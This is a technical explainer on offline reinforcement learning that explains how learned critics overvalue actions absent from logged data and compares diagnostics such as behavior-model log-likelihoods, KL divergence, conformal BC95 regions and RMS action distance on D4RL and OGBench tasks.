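# Measuring Out-of-Support Actions and Value Overestimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning

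## How an agent trained on logged data comes to prefer actions it has never seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. In the usual online form, the agent acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, and nobody tries out its decision rule until training is over. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine, where treatment histories are plentiful but no clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

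Simply imitating the logged behavior would be comparatively safe, but the goal is usually to improve on it, which requires taking some different actions. The agent therefore has to estimate what would have happened under those actions, and the data may contain no examples of them.

### Policies, returns and Q-values

At each step the agent is in a state *s*, a description of its situation (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints). It takes an action *a*, such as a set of torques at those joints, receives a number called the reward *r*, and moves to the next state *s′*. The dataset is a list of these transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*).

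The return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards, with each later reward counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The behavior policy produced the log. It may come from a doctor, a hand-written controller or a mixture of sources, and often nobody knows it exactly. The learned policy is the one that training produces and that someone would deploy. A Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), is an estimate of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy afterwards.

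The support is the set of actions that the behavior policy takes in a given state with more than some threshold probability (or density, where actions are continuous). This definition follows *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019), which counts a policy as inside the support if it gives zero probability to every action outside that set. With a threshold of 1%, an action logged 5% of the time belongs to the support just as fully as one logged 60% of the time. Most papers call an action outside the support "out-of-distribution", though "out-of-support" is more exact.

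### The target and the error it carries

Q-learning, the method behind most of the algorithms here, goes through the logged transitions and moves each Q(*s*, *a*) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the next state. The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the algorithm's own current estimate. Training an estimate towards another estimate is called bootstrapping, and one such update is called a backup. When actions are continuous, the algorithm cannot search through all of them, so a second network, the actor, learns to output an action with a high Q-value, which is used in place of the maximizing action. The network that estimates the Q-values is called the critic.

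Suppose a log of human driving contains a transition that ends in *s′*, a car approaching a red light. Every driver in the log braked there. Braking has a true value of 10, which the critic estimates correctly. Accelerating has a true value of −50, but it never appears in the log. A neural network gives an output for any input, and the critic happens to estimate accelerating at 14. The maximum Q-value at *s′* is therefore 14 rather than 10, which makes the target for the transition about 4 too high. Training on this target raises the Q-value of the preceding action, which the drivers did take, and the next backup carries the error to the transitions one step earlier.

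In online training, the car would accelerate and receive the penalty, and training on this new transition would lower the estimate. An offline agent can't collect that transition, so the error isn't corrected. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an overestimate inflates the target and the inflated values push the policy further towards the bad action.

Kumar and colleagues bound how much error can accumulate in a Q-value. After each round of training, the total error is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state from the previous round. They expect the new error to be high for actions missing from the log, since training never directly reduces it there.

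During training, the critic evaluates only states from the log, as Levine and colleagues point out, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. After deployment, the states can be unfamiliar too. Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, because uneven errors can change the ranking of the actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all values rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the policy would be no worse.

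### Where the wrong estimates come from

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for error that arises because the data do not match what the current policy would do. They trace it to three sources.

Absent data, as in the red light example, means that the log does not contain the action. The quality of the value estimate then depends on how much similar data the log has and how well the network generalizes from it. Without similar data, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

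Model bias affects actions that the log does contain. When outcomes are partly random, the algorithm uses the frequency of each next state in the data in place of its true probability. If the log shows a treatment twice and both patients recovered, the critic is trained as if the treatment always works.

Training mismatch can occur even when data are sufficient. Standard training samples transitions uniformly, so an action that makes up a thousandth of the log makes up about a thousandth of the samples used to compute the loss. The network can estimate such an action's value badly while barely raising the loss, and the learned policy may then choose that action all the time. Reweighting the loss towards the learned policy's actions helps only if the log contains them.

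The upward bias comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values, which selects overestimated actions over underestimated ones. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this maximization bias. None of these sources of error favors overestimates on its own, and Fujimoto and colleagues state that extrapolation error need not be positive.

### How large the bias can grow

Suppose a state has ten unlogged actions, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the target uses the largest of the ten, which averages about 1.54. That average would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. Van Hasselt and colleagues simulated actions with equal true values and standard normal errors, and found the same growth with the number of actions. *ADDQ* (2025) derives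 a lower bound for a related problem, in which the bias also increases with the variance of the rewards.

If every backup adds the bias again and the values in the next state are already too high by B, the new target is too high by 0.99 × (B + 1.54). Starting from zero, the excess is about 1.5 after one round, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred, and it settles near 1.54 × 99, or about 152. All rewards in this example are zero, so the correct value is still 0. The excess depends heavily on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.9 it would settle near 14.

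The assumption that each backup adds the bias again is strong. If the algorithm kept its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each state and action, the entries for unlogged actions would never change, so the inflation could not exceed the largest error among them. A neural network shares its weights between actions, so raising the values of logged actions tends to raise the values of unlogged ones. The figure of 152 depends on both rising by the same amount. If the unlogged values rose by more than 1/γ times as much (about 1.01 here), the Q-values would grow without limit, which is called Q-value divergence.

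### Unfamiliar actions and wrong values

An action can lie outside the support and have an accurate Q-value, and it can lie inside the support and have a bad one.

| | Q-value about right | Q-value wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the support** | The environment has no randomness, and the policy uses only logged transitions. | The log shows a risky treatment twice, and it happened to work both times. |
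| **Outside the support** | Drivers steered at 10 or 14 degrees; the policy picks 12, the outcome varies smoothly, and the network interpolates well. | A standard online algorithm, trained on expert data for a simulated running robot, earns negative returns while its Q-values are huge. |

The entry in the top left cell is based on a proof by Fujimoto and colleagues. They show that in a deterministic environment, extrapolation error is zero for any reward function if and only if the policy uses only state-action pairs that appear in the data. One logged example of each pair is enough, but a stochastic environment may require infinitely many.

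The bottom right cell comes from Kumar and colleagues, who trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on expert data for the HalfCheetah robot. More data did not close the gap between returns and Q-values, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. They attribute the gap to out-of-support actions, which the mechanism makes plausible. But their plot shows only returns and Q-values, not how likely the chosen actions were under the behavior policy. The result's column in the table is therefore established, but its row has to be inferred.

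The rows and columns therefore need separate measurements. An action's likelihood under the logged behavior is evidence of which row it belongs in, while the value gap (predicted return minus realized return) is evidence of the column.

### The algorithms that recur

Most offline methods, according to *SMAC*, keep the policy's actions close to the data, restrict the actions that may enter the target, or push down the Q-values of unlogged actions. Six algorithms come up again and again:

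- SAC is an actor-critic algorithm for online learning that gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied. It has no protection against unlogged actions, which makes it a useful baseline.
- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the log. A second network adjusts the proposals slightly, and the algorithm takes the one with the highest Q-value.
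- BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), from Kumar and colleagues, lets the actor seek high Q-values while a penalty computed from samples holds it near the support.
- TD3+BC comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They take TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, and add an imitation term, so that the actor maximizes λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is its own action, *a* the logged one and λ the weight on the Q-value.
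- CQL (conservative Q-learning) changes the critic instead. As *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes it, CQL penalizes the Q-values of out-of-support actions that the learned policy proposes.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains its critic on logged actions only, so that no target ever requires the Q-value of an unlogged one. Its actor then imitates the log, with more weight on the actions that look better than average.

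### D4RL

Researchers commonly compare these algorithms on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for offline learning. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers can run the finished policy. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because a new policy may take actions that the log does not contain, and methods for estimating its return from the log alone were not yet reliable enough. The simulator also makes the measurements easier because it provides the policy's realized return, which a hospital could not safely collect.

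Scores run roughly from 0 to 100: 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score). Values below 0 and above 100 can occur. The tasks that matter most here are three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which have to run or hop forwards. Their datasets differ in who produced the actions:

| Dataset | Source of the logged actions | Steps in the log |
|---|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
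| medium | A SAC agent whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | Everything the agent recorded on its way to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 in the first release |
| medium-expert | Medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million |
| expert | A fully trained SAC agent | 1 million |

*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the medium policy achieves about a third of the expert's performance. The dataset types also differ in how much of the action space they cover. Levine and colleagues note that if the behavior policy chose actions uniformly at random, no action would be out of distribution, and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm could do very well. An expert repeats nearly the same action in a given state, so almost any other action is outside the data's support.

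The first D4RL results partly fit this explanation. On the medium dataset for HalfCheetah, SAC trained offline scored −4.3, worse than random play, while behavior cloning, which imitates the logged actions, scored 36.1 and CQL scored 44.4. On the random dataset for the same robot, SAC scored 30.5, not far below CQL's 35.4 and well above behavior cloning's 2.1. But on medium-replay, which mixes the actions of many successive policies, SAC scored only −2.4. That dataset is about a tenth the size of the other two, so the comparison does not separate the effect of coverage from that of size. The scores are also not enough to tell whether SAC failed because it chose unlogged actions, because it overvalued them, or for some other reason.

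## Scoring chosen actions by their likelihood under the logged behavior

Researchers check whether a policy has moved to unlogged actions, as the offline SAC agent may have done on HalfCheetah, by estimating how likely its actions were under the logged behavior. This requires a model of the behavior policy, because the log usually contains the actions but not their probabilities. It doesn't require a simulator or the critic.

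### Computing the score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold back some of the logged trajectories and fit a behavior model β̂ to the rest. Given a state, the model returns a probability density over actions, and training raises the density of the actions in the log.
2. Choose a set of states and record the action that the learned policy takes in each one.
3. Compute the log-likelihood, log β̂(*a* | *s*), of each recorded action.
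4. Compute the same quantity for the held-back logged actions and compare the two sets of scores.

Holding out whole trajectories is better than holding out single steps. Consecutive steps of a simulated robot are nearly identical, so training on one amounts to training on the next.

The scores use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. An action that scores 1 nat lower is about 2.7 times less likely. For continuous actions, the score is the logarithm of a density, so its absolute level depends on the action's units. For example, recording a steering angle in degrees instead of radians lowers every score by about 4 nats. A score of −3 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of logged actions for comparison.

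Likelihood has an advantage over the distance between a chosen action and a logged one because it accounts for how much the logged actions vary. Ten degrees of extra steering, for example, is unremarkable in a car park but extreme on a motorway, where steering varies much less.

### Why the mean is not enough

Two statistics summarize the scores of *n* actions, where τ is a chosen threshold:

mean log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ log β̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)

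fraction below threshold = (number of actions with log β̂(aᵢ | sᵢ) < τ) / n

The mean likelihood of the chosen actions can show that the whole policy has shifted away from the log, but it can hide a minority of very unlikely actions. The fraction of chosen actions with very low likelihood detects that minority.

Suppose the behavior policy is Gaussian, with independent variation in each of *d* action dimensions. The most likely action is the average one, and any other action scores lower by

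loss = ½ (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average in that dimension. With three dimensions, an action 3 standard deviations off in each of them loses ½ × 27 = 13.5 nats. A logged action loses 1.5 nats on average, because each z² averages 1.

Suppose a learned policy chooses the most likely action in 90% of states and one of these extreme actions in the other 10%. Its mean loss is 1.35 nats, lower than the logged actions' 1.5, so the mean makes the policy look closer to the logged behavior than the logged actions themselves. Counting the actions with a loss above 10 nats exposes the problem, since they make up 10% of the policy's actions and about 0.02% of the logged ones.

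The mean log density can also exaggerate how far a policy strays from the logged behavior. If one action in a thousand is 100 standard deviations off in one dimension, its log density falls by 5,000 nats and the mean falls by 5, even if the rest are ordinary. A percentile is less sensitive to such outliers. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) plots the whole distribution of log densities for the learned policy's actions at logged states and summarizes it by the 5th percentile. This percentile is close to the formal definition of a support constraint, which requires every action's density to exceed the threshold, although the paper's algorithm, SPOT, penalizes only a low average log density during training.

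### The two directions of the KL divergence

Many papers report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions. It has two directions, and they detect different things:

KL(π‖β) = average of log π(a | s) − log β(a | s), over actions drawn from the learned policy π

KL(β‖π) = average of log β(a | s) − log π(a | s), over actions drawn from the behavior policy β

KL(π‖β) is large when the learned policy often takes actions that the behavior policy rarely takes. KL(β‖π) is large when the learned policy rarely takes actions that are common in the log, but an improved policy should usually avoid the bad ones among them. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, chose KL(π‖β), often called the reverse KL, because it pushes the policy to stay within the support without having to cover all of it. They fitted the behavior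 model by imitation for 500,000 training steps. To track the divergence during training, they drew 10 of the policy's actions at each state in a batch and averaged the differences in log density between the policy and the behavior model. They found that the divergence correlated with errors in the Q-values.

Even KL(π‖β) does not measure support directly. Suppose the log contains action A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. With a support threshold of 1%, only C is out of support.

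| Learned policy | Actions outside the support | KL(π‖β) | KL(β‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0% | 0.51 | infinite |
| Copies the log 90% of the time and otherwise takes C | 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The KL divergence is smaller for the second policy in both directions, although that policy takes an unsupported action a tenth of the time. KL(β‖π) penalizes the first policy for never taking B, and KL(π‖β) penalizes it for concentrating on A, which the behavior policy did not always take. The example fits a warning in *ReFORM* by Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) that penalizing a statistical distance from the behavior policy limits improvement and may still allow out-of-support actions.

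With continuous actions the effect of concentration can be larger. For one-dimensional Gaussian policies with means μ and standard deviations σ,

KL(π‖β) = ln(σ_β/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_β)²) / (2σ_β²) − ½

If the means coincide and the learned policy has a hundredth of the behavior policy's spread, the divergence is 4.1 nats, even though nearly all of the learned policy's actions are close to the behavior policy's most likely action. As the learned policy becomes deterministic, the divergence goes to infinity. When Wu and colleagues trained a stochastic version of SPOT without a bonus for varied actions, its standard deviation quickly fell to nearly zero. For a deterministic actor such as TD3+BC's, the KL divergence is useless, and researchers have to rely on the log-likelihoods.

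### Where to set the threshold

A loss of 13.5 nats is extraordinary for an action with three dimensions. It is unremarkable for one with 24, because every dimension adds its own ordinary variation. In D4RL, the Hopper robot has three-dimensional actions, and the simulated hand in the pen-turning task has 24-dimensional ones. If the behavior policy were Gaussian and the model exact, the figures would be:

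| | 3 dimensions | 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a logged action | 1.5 nats | 12 nats |
| Loss that 5% of logged actions exceed | 3.9 nats | 18.2 nats |
| Logged actions that lose more than 13.5 nats | about 6 in a million | about 30% |

A threshold that works for Hopper would thus reject a large part of the logged behavior for the hand. Real behavior policies are not exactly Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from the likelihoods of held-out logged actions, for example at their 5th percentile. A policy that reproduced the log perfectly would then have about 5% of its actions below the threshold, so the baseline for other policies is 5% rather than zero.

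The likelihood threshold has to be set on held-out actions because a model tends to assign higher likelihood to the actions it was fitted to than to new ones from the same source. A threshold set on the training actions would be too strict and would make the learned policy look worse than it is.

A calibrated threshold can still miss a large deviation in a single dimension. In 24 dimensions, a policy could choose the average action in 23 and be 6 standard deviations off in the last. Its loss would be 18 nats, just inside the 5% threshold, though turning a joint that far might greatly affect the robot. Scoring each dimension separately would reveal the deviation.

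A single log-likelihood threshold for all states can also reject the most likely action in one state while accepting an unlikely action in another. Suppose actions are one-dimensional and the behavior policy is Gaussian, with a standard deviation 100 times larger in the first state than in the second. Its peak density is then 100 times lower in the first state, which puts the log-density of the most likely action there 4.6 nats below the peak in the second. An action 3 standard deviations from the mean in the second state is only 4.5 nats below that same peak, so it scores higher. Measuring how far each action's log-density falls below the peak in its own state removes this effect if the model is Gaussian.

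The choice of percentile also affects comparisons between datasets. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction error in place of likelihood. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from logged actions, then adds noise to a chosen action and measures how far the cleaned version is from the original. The error tends to be larger for unfamiliar actions, and an action counts as out-of-distribution if its error exceeds a given percentile of the errors on the logged data. The paper sets this percentile separately for each dataset, between the 60th and the 99th, so the share of logged actions that themselves count as out-of-distribution ranges from 40% down to 1%.

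On HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the learned policy's actions that were in-distribution, in batches of 256, and found that it rose during training. The share was highest on medium-replay data and lowest on medium-expert data, which they attribute to the narrow range of actions in the medium-expert data. Their listed threshold is the 80th percentile for medium-expert and the 99th for the other datasets. Even a policy that perfectly reproduced the logged behavior would have about 20% of its actions flagged as out-of-distribution on medium-expert and 1% on the others, so the threshold may explain part of the difference.

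A strict definition of "outside" also misses things. In another test, Wang and colleagues added random noise to 5,000 logged actions and applied the 99th-percentile threshold:

| Actions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Original logged actions | 0.9% |
| With noise of scale 0.5 | 58% |
| With noise of scale 1 | 97% |
| With noise of scale 5 | 100% |

Some of the unflagged actions may be correctly unflagged, since a random disturbance is sometimes small and can produce an action the log supports. Still, a low share of flagged actions is weaker evidence of safety when the policy has moved only a moderate distance.

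### A region calibrated in each state

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a diagnostic that sets a separate threshold in every state. A log with continuous states rarely contains more than one action for any of them, so the diagnostic draws as many reference actions as it needs from a policy trained by behavior cloning. The task is Cube Double, in which a robot arm has to move two cubes. It is part of OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from logs to reach specified goals.

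Lin and colleagues sample 32 logged trajectories. From each, they take the midpoint state and use the final state as the goal. In each midpoint state, they draw 1,000 actions from an actor trained with CQL and 1,000 from the cloned policy.

Half of the cloned actions, 500 in total, determine the shape of the region. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which these actions vary most and projects them onto the plane those directions define. A kernel density estimate then places a small Gaussian bump on each projected point and sums the bumps to give a density anywhere on the plane.

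The other 500 cloned actions set the threshold through split-conformal calibration. Each action's score is its negative log density, so unusual actions score high. The cutoff is the 476th smallest score, because 95% of 501 rounds up to 476. Any action that scores above the cutoff lies outside the region, which the paper calls BC95.

The 501 is the 500 calibration actions plus one new action. If the new action comes from the cloned policy, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so its chance of falling outside the region is 25 in 501, or about 5%. This holds even if the density estimate fits badly, although a bad fit can make the region needlessly large. Lin and colleagues repeat the procedure five times and average the results.

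They applied it to CQL at several values of α, the weight on its Q-value penalty. The actor's objective stayed the same, so the penalty could influence the actor only through the critic. As α increased, the share of CQL actions outside BC95 fell at first, reaching its minimum at α = 2. The success rate peaked at α = 10. At still larger values, the share outside BC95 no longer fell steadily and the success rate declined.

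The setting that kept the most actions inside the region did not perform best, and a heavier penalty did not reliably bring the actions closer to the log. Lin and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty lowers all Q-values, making it harder for the critic to tell supported actions from unsupported ones. This is plausible, but the two curves are not enough to confirm it. The curves may also describe somewhat different behavior, because the share of actions outside the region comes from sampled actions, while the success rate comes from deterministic evaluation. If the actor's distribution is wide, samples can fall outside the region even when its central action is well inside.

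The paper cautions that the measure is "not a formal environment-level OOD test". It measures how far an action deviates from a cloned policy's actions in the same state, after projection onto a two-dimensional plane. PCA keeps the directions in which the cloned actions vary most and discards those in which they hardly vary. Even a small change in a discarded direction would be unlike anything in the log, so an action could be far outside the support and still project onto the middle of the region.

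The reverse error is possible too. A region that holds 95% of the cloned actions leaves out the rarest 5%, some of which may be well supported by the log. A related experiment in the same paper illustrates this. On AntSoccer, where a four-legged robot moves a ball, Lin and colleagues trained three diffusion actors from the same starting point and measured the share of actions outside BC95:

| Training of the actor | Outside BC95 |
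|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.8% |
| Imitation plus a term that favors logged actions the critic rates highly (CRR) | 31.3% |
| Imitation plus direct maximization of the Q-value (TD3) | 16.8% |

The imitation actor is the control, and 6.8% of its actions fall outside BC95, close to the expected 5%. The share is much higher for both actors that used a critic. It is highest for the CRR actor, even though its training terms fit it only to logged actions and never directly reward an unlogged one. The CRR actor may have generalized badly, or it may have learned to prefer good actions that are rare in the log. Either would raise the share outside BC95, but only bad generalization would mean that the actor had left the support.

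### When the behavior model is wrong

All of these scores are unreliable if the behavior model fits the logged actions poorly. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or the right, equally often, by steering close to −1 or +1. If a single Gaussian is fitted to these actions, its density is highest at 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle gets the best score. Setting a threshold on held-out data does not fix this, because the logged actions score about half a nat lower than the crash, so any threshold that accepts them also accepts the crash.

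More flexible models can represent several clusters of actions, but some of them estimate density poorly. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares behavior models on data with four clusters. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates actions from a compressed random code, found all four clusters but also assigned density to the gaps between them. A diffusion model produced good samples, but the lower bound used in place of its log density barely separated the clusters. Only a flow model, which turns noise into actions through steps whose effect on density can be calculated, both produced good samples and estimated density well.

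The diffusion model's reconstruction error may indicate an action's likelihood better than its density bound does. Wang and colleagues found that the error had a 0.97 correlation with the true negative log-likelihood on a known mixture of four Gaussians. On HalfCheetah medium-replay the correlation was 0.78, but there they had to compare the error with a VAE's estimate, which they regard as only a rough approximation.

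Behavior models can also fail in states far from the data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted Gaussian neural networks to expert demonstrations and found that the predicted standard deviation, σ_β, collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown. The formula for KL(π‖β) divides the squared difference between the means by 2σ_β², so a tenfold drop in σ_β makes that term a hundred times larger. The action then looks extreme when the problem is that the state is unfamiliar.

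Likelihood scores can also mislead when they come from the same model that was used as a penalty during training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an optimizer held close to a learned imitator can exploit unusual actions that the imitator is not confident enough to rule out. Those actions would also pass a later check against that imitator. Wu and colleagues scored SPOT's actions with the density estimator that SPOT had trained against, which may have favored SPOT over the other methods in their comparison. A separately fitted model, preferably of a different type, would be a fairer test.

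## Which actions and which states to measure

A trained agent can do well or badly on a likelihood test, depending on which of its actions the researcher scores and in which states. During training, the critic's targets use the actor's actions at logged next states. After training, the actor's actions influence which states it reaches next.

| Actions to score | States to score them in | Why an unlogged action matters there |
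|---|---|---|
| Target actions | Logged next states | A wrong value enters the target, and bootstrapping spreads it. |
| Deployed actions | Logged states | The final policy prefers something the log lacks, though it may rarely visit these states. |
| Deployed actions | States the policy reaches by itself | The action affects the realized return and may lead to still less familiar states. |

Checking only the final actor can miss bad target actions from earlier in training. If the actor produced an unlogged action early on, the resulting error can remain in the critic after the actor stops producing that action.

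In TD3+BC, target actions and deployed actions are nearly the same. The target action comes from a slowly updated copy of the actor, with a little random noise added. By the end of training, this copy usually differs little from the actor. Other algorithms completely separate target actions from deployed actions.

### How IQL can deploy an action it never evaluated

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed IQL so that no unlogged action enters its training. Besides Q(*s*, *a*), the algorithm trains a second network, V(*s*), which estimates the value of the better logged actions in a state. The target for Q(*s*, *a*) is then

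r + γV(s′)

This target requires no action at *s′*, so no actor has to propose one. V itself learns from the Q-values of logged actions, through a lopsided squared error:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an action with a Q-value above V nine times as heavily as one below it. Suppose the logged actions in some state have Q-values of 0, 0 and 10. Their mean is 3.3, but the loss is smallest at V = 8.2, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches 10. So V approximates the highest Q-value among the logged actions without a search.

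The actor does not influence either network. It learns by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each logged action with weight exp(β(Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))), where β sets how strongly the weights favor better actions. This step also trains only on logged actions, but the actor usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian, and the mean of several logged actions may not be in the dataset.

For the drivers who steer around an obstacle at −1 or +1, the fitted mean is again 0 if both sides are equally good, and the car crashes. Raising β doesn't change this, because the weights stay equal. It helps only when one side is better. If passing on the right is worth 1 more than passing on the left, the mean is 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 3.

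*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that IQL's values describe the behavior policy with its probabilities reweighted, by τ for actions with Q-values above V and by 1 − τ for those below. Reweighting cannot give probability to an action that had none, so this implicit policy stays inside the support. But it can have several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. In a one-step task with three logged actions, the Gaussian actor misfitted the implicit policy at every value of β tested. An ordinary critic can adjust to the actor's limitations because it evaluates the actor's own actions, but IQL's critic cannot. *IDQL* therefore draws candidate actions from a diffusion model of the logged behavior and deploys the one with the highest Q-value.

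*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) reports that AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the logged actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This gives little protection in the obstacle example, because 0 lies between −1 and +1. The paper also compares AWR with an actor trained directly to raise the Q-value of its own actions, with an imitation term that keeps it near the logged actions, much as in TD3+BC. That actor can leave the hull, yet it almost always performed better across eight environments, even with the same critic. So leaving the logged actions at deployment is not a failure in itself.

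### The distance to the recorded next action

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured target actions and deployed actions separately. They took logged transitions that they had set aside for validation and compared an actor's action at each next state with the action that the log records there. Their root-mean-square (RMS) distance is

D(π) = √[ (1 / (m n)) Σ ‖π(s′ᵢ) − aᵢ₊₁‖² ]

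Here *m* is the number of transitions, *n* the number of action dimensions, and aᵢ₊₁ the recorded next action. The result is a typical difference per dimension, and computing it does not require a behavior model.

Even the behavior policy has a nonzero distance, because logged actions vary within a state. On average, the squared distance between an actor's action and the logged action equals the squared distance from the actor's action to the average logged action, plus the variance of the logged actions. If steering in some state has a standard deviation of 0.3, an actor that always outputs the average has an RMS distance of 0.3. An actor that draws a fresh action from the behavior policy has an RMS distance of 0.42, because both its action and the logged action vary.

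The average action always has the smallest RMS distance to the data, whether or not anyone took it. In the obstacle example, driving straight ahead has a distance of 1, while always passing on the right has a distance of 1.41, so the measure ranks driving into the obstacle as closer to the data. RMS distance can therefore show how far an actor has moved, but not whether its actions have support.

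### One actor for the targets, another for deployment

Choi and colleagues used the distance to study a multi-stage version of TD3+BC. In their notation, TD3+BC gives the Q-value a weight of 2*T* against the squared distance from the logged action, so a larger *T* lets the actor move further from the data. The four-stage version trains four actors, each with a quarter of *T*. The first stays near the logged actions, and each later actor stays near the one before it. The first actor supplies every target action, and only the fourth acts in the environment.

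They compared the methods on nine D4RL datasets (medium, medium-replay and expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), at five values of *T* from 4 to 20, with two training runs each. At equal *T*, the actor supplying the targets was closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's target actor. The deployed actor was farther away, with a median distance 1.365 times that of its own first actor. Both distances include the same spread of logged actions, so the deployed actor's distance from the average logged action grew by a larger factor.

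In a second diagnostic, Choi and colleagues measured how much the target actions alter the targets. They used one TD3+BC critic to compare the value of each proposed action with that of the recorded action. The typical difference was smaller for the four-stage method, by a median of 38%. A researcher who scored only the target actions would conclude that the method stays closer to the data than TD3+BC does, and would miss how far the deployed actor had moved.

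The main experiment covered 18 values of *T* on the same nine datasets, with four training runs each. The table gives mean D4RL scores and, in the last two columns, the share of combinations of dataset and *T* that averaged below 20:

| Anchor to the data | TD3+BC score | Four-stage score | TD3+BC below 20 | Four-stage below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*T* up to 1.5) | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0% | 1.9% |
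| Weaker (above 1.5, up to 10) | 41.9 | 79.9 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Weakest (above 10, up to 40) | 19.3 | 41.4 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

Comparing the methods at equal *T* favors the four-stage method, because its later actors don't influence the critic. At *T* = 4, it therefore trains its critic just as TD3+BC does at *T* = 1. In the middle range, its first actors alone averaged about 70, far above TD3+BC's 41.9. The deployed actors averaged about 9 points more than the first actors, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from −5.4 to 23.6.

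A fairer test is to choose a suitable *T* for each method. When Choi and colleagues chose *T* on two of the robots and tested on the third, the four-stage method averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The four-stage method scored 17.1 points higher on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

The results fit the idea that distance matters more in the targets than at deployment, but they don't confirm it. Choi and colleagues caution that their diagnostic "does not establish that either actor has a more accurate critic". The 38% figure doesn't confirm the idea either, because it describes differences within one learned critic, not realized returns.

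A deployed actor can also fail even when its critic's training targets never involve an unlogged action. In the same paper, Gaussian actors learned from IQL critics, which have this property. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah at *T* = 1.5, actors that directly raised their Q-values collapsed, while AWR actors kept a high return. The same *T* does not move both types of actor by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show which would be safer at equal distance. The result still qualifies the advantage that Park and colleagues found for actors that directly raise their Q-values.

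### States the policy reaches by itself

The distances above and Lin and colleagues' BC95 measurements all come from logged states. A deployed policy soon reaches other states, and small deviations add up. If the policy has an independent 1% chance of taking an unlogged action at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without taking one, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

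Levine and colleagues bound how far the visited states can drift. If KL(π‖β) is at most ε in every state, the KL divergence between the two policies' state distributions is at most of the order of ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. They call the bound very loose in practice, so it guarantees little unless the policy barely differs from the logged behavior.

The critic's training does not prevent this drift. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two policies on the medium dataset for Walker2d. One policy took the action with the highest value under an IQL critic, and the states it visited shifted noticeably away from the logged states. The other policy imitated logged actions conditional on a desired return, and it stayed among the logged states.

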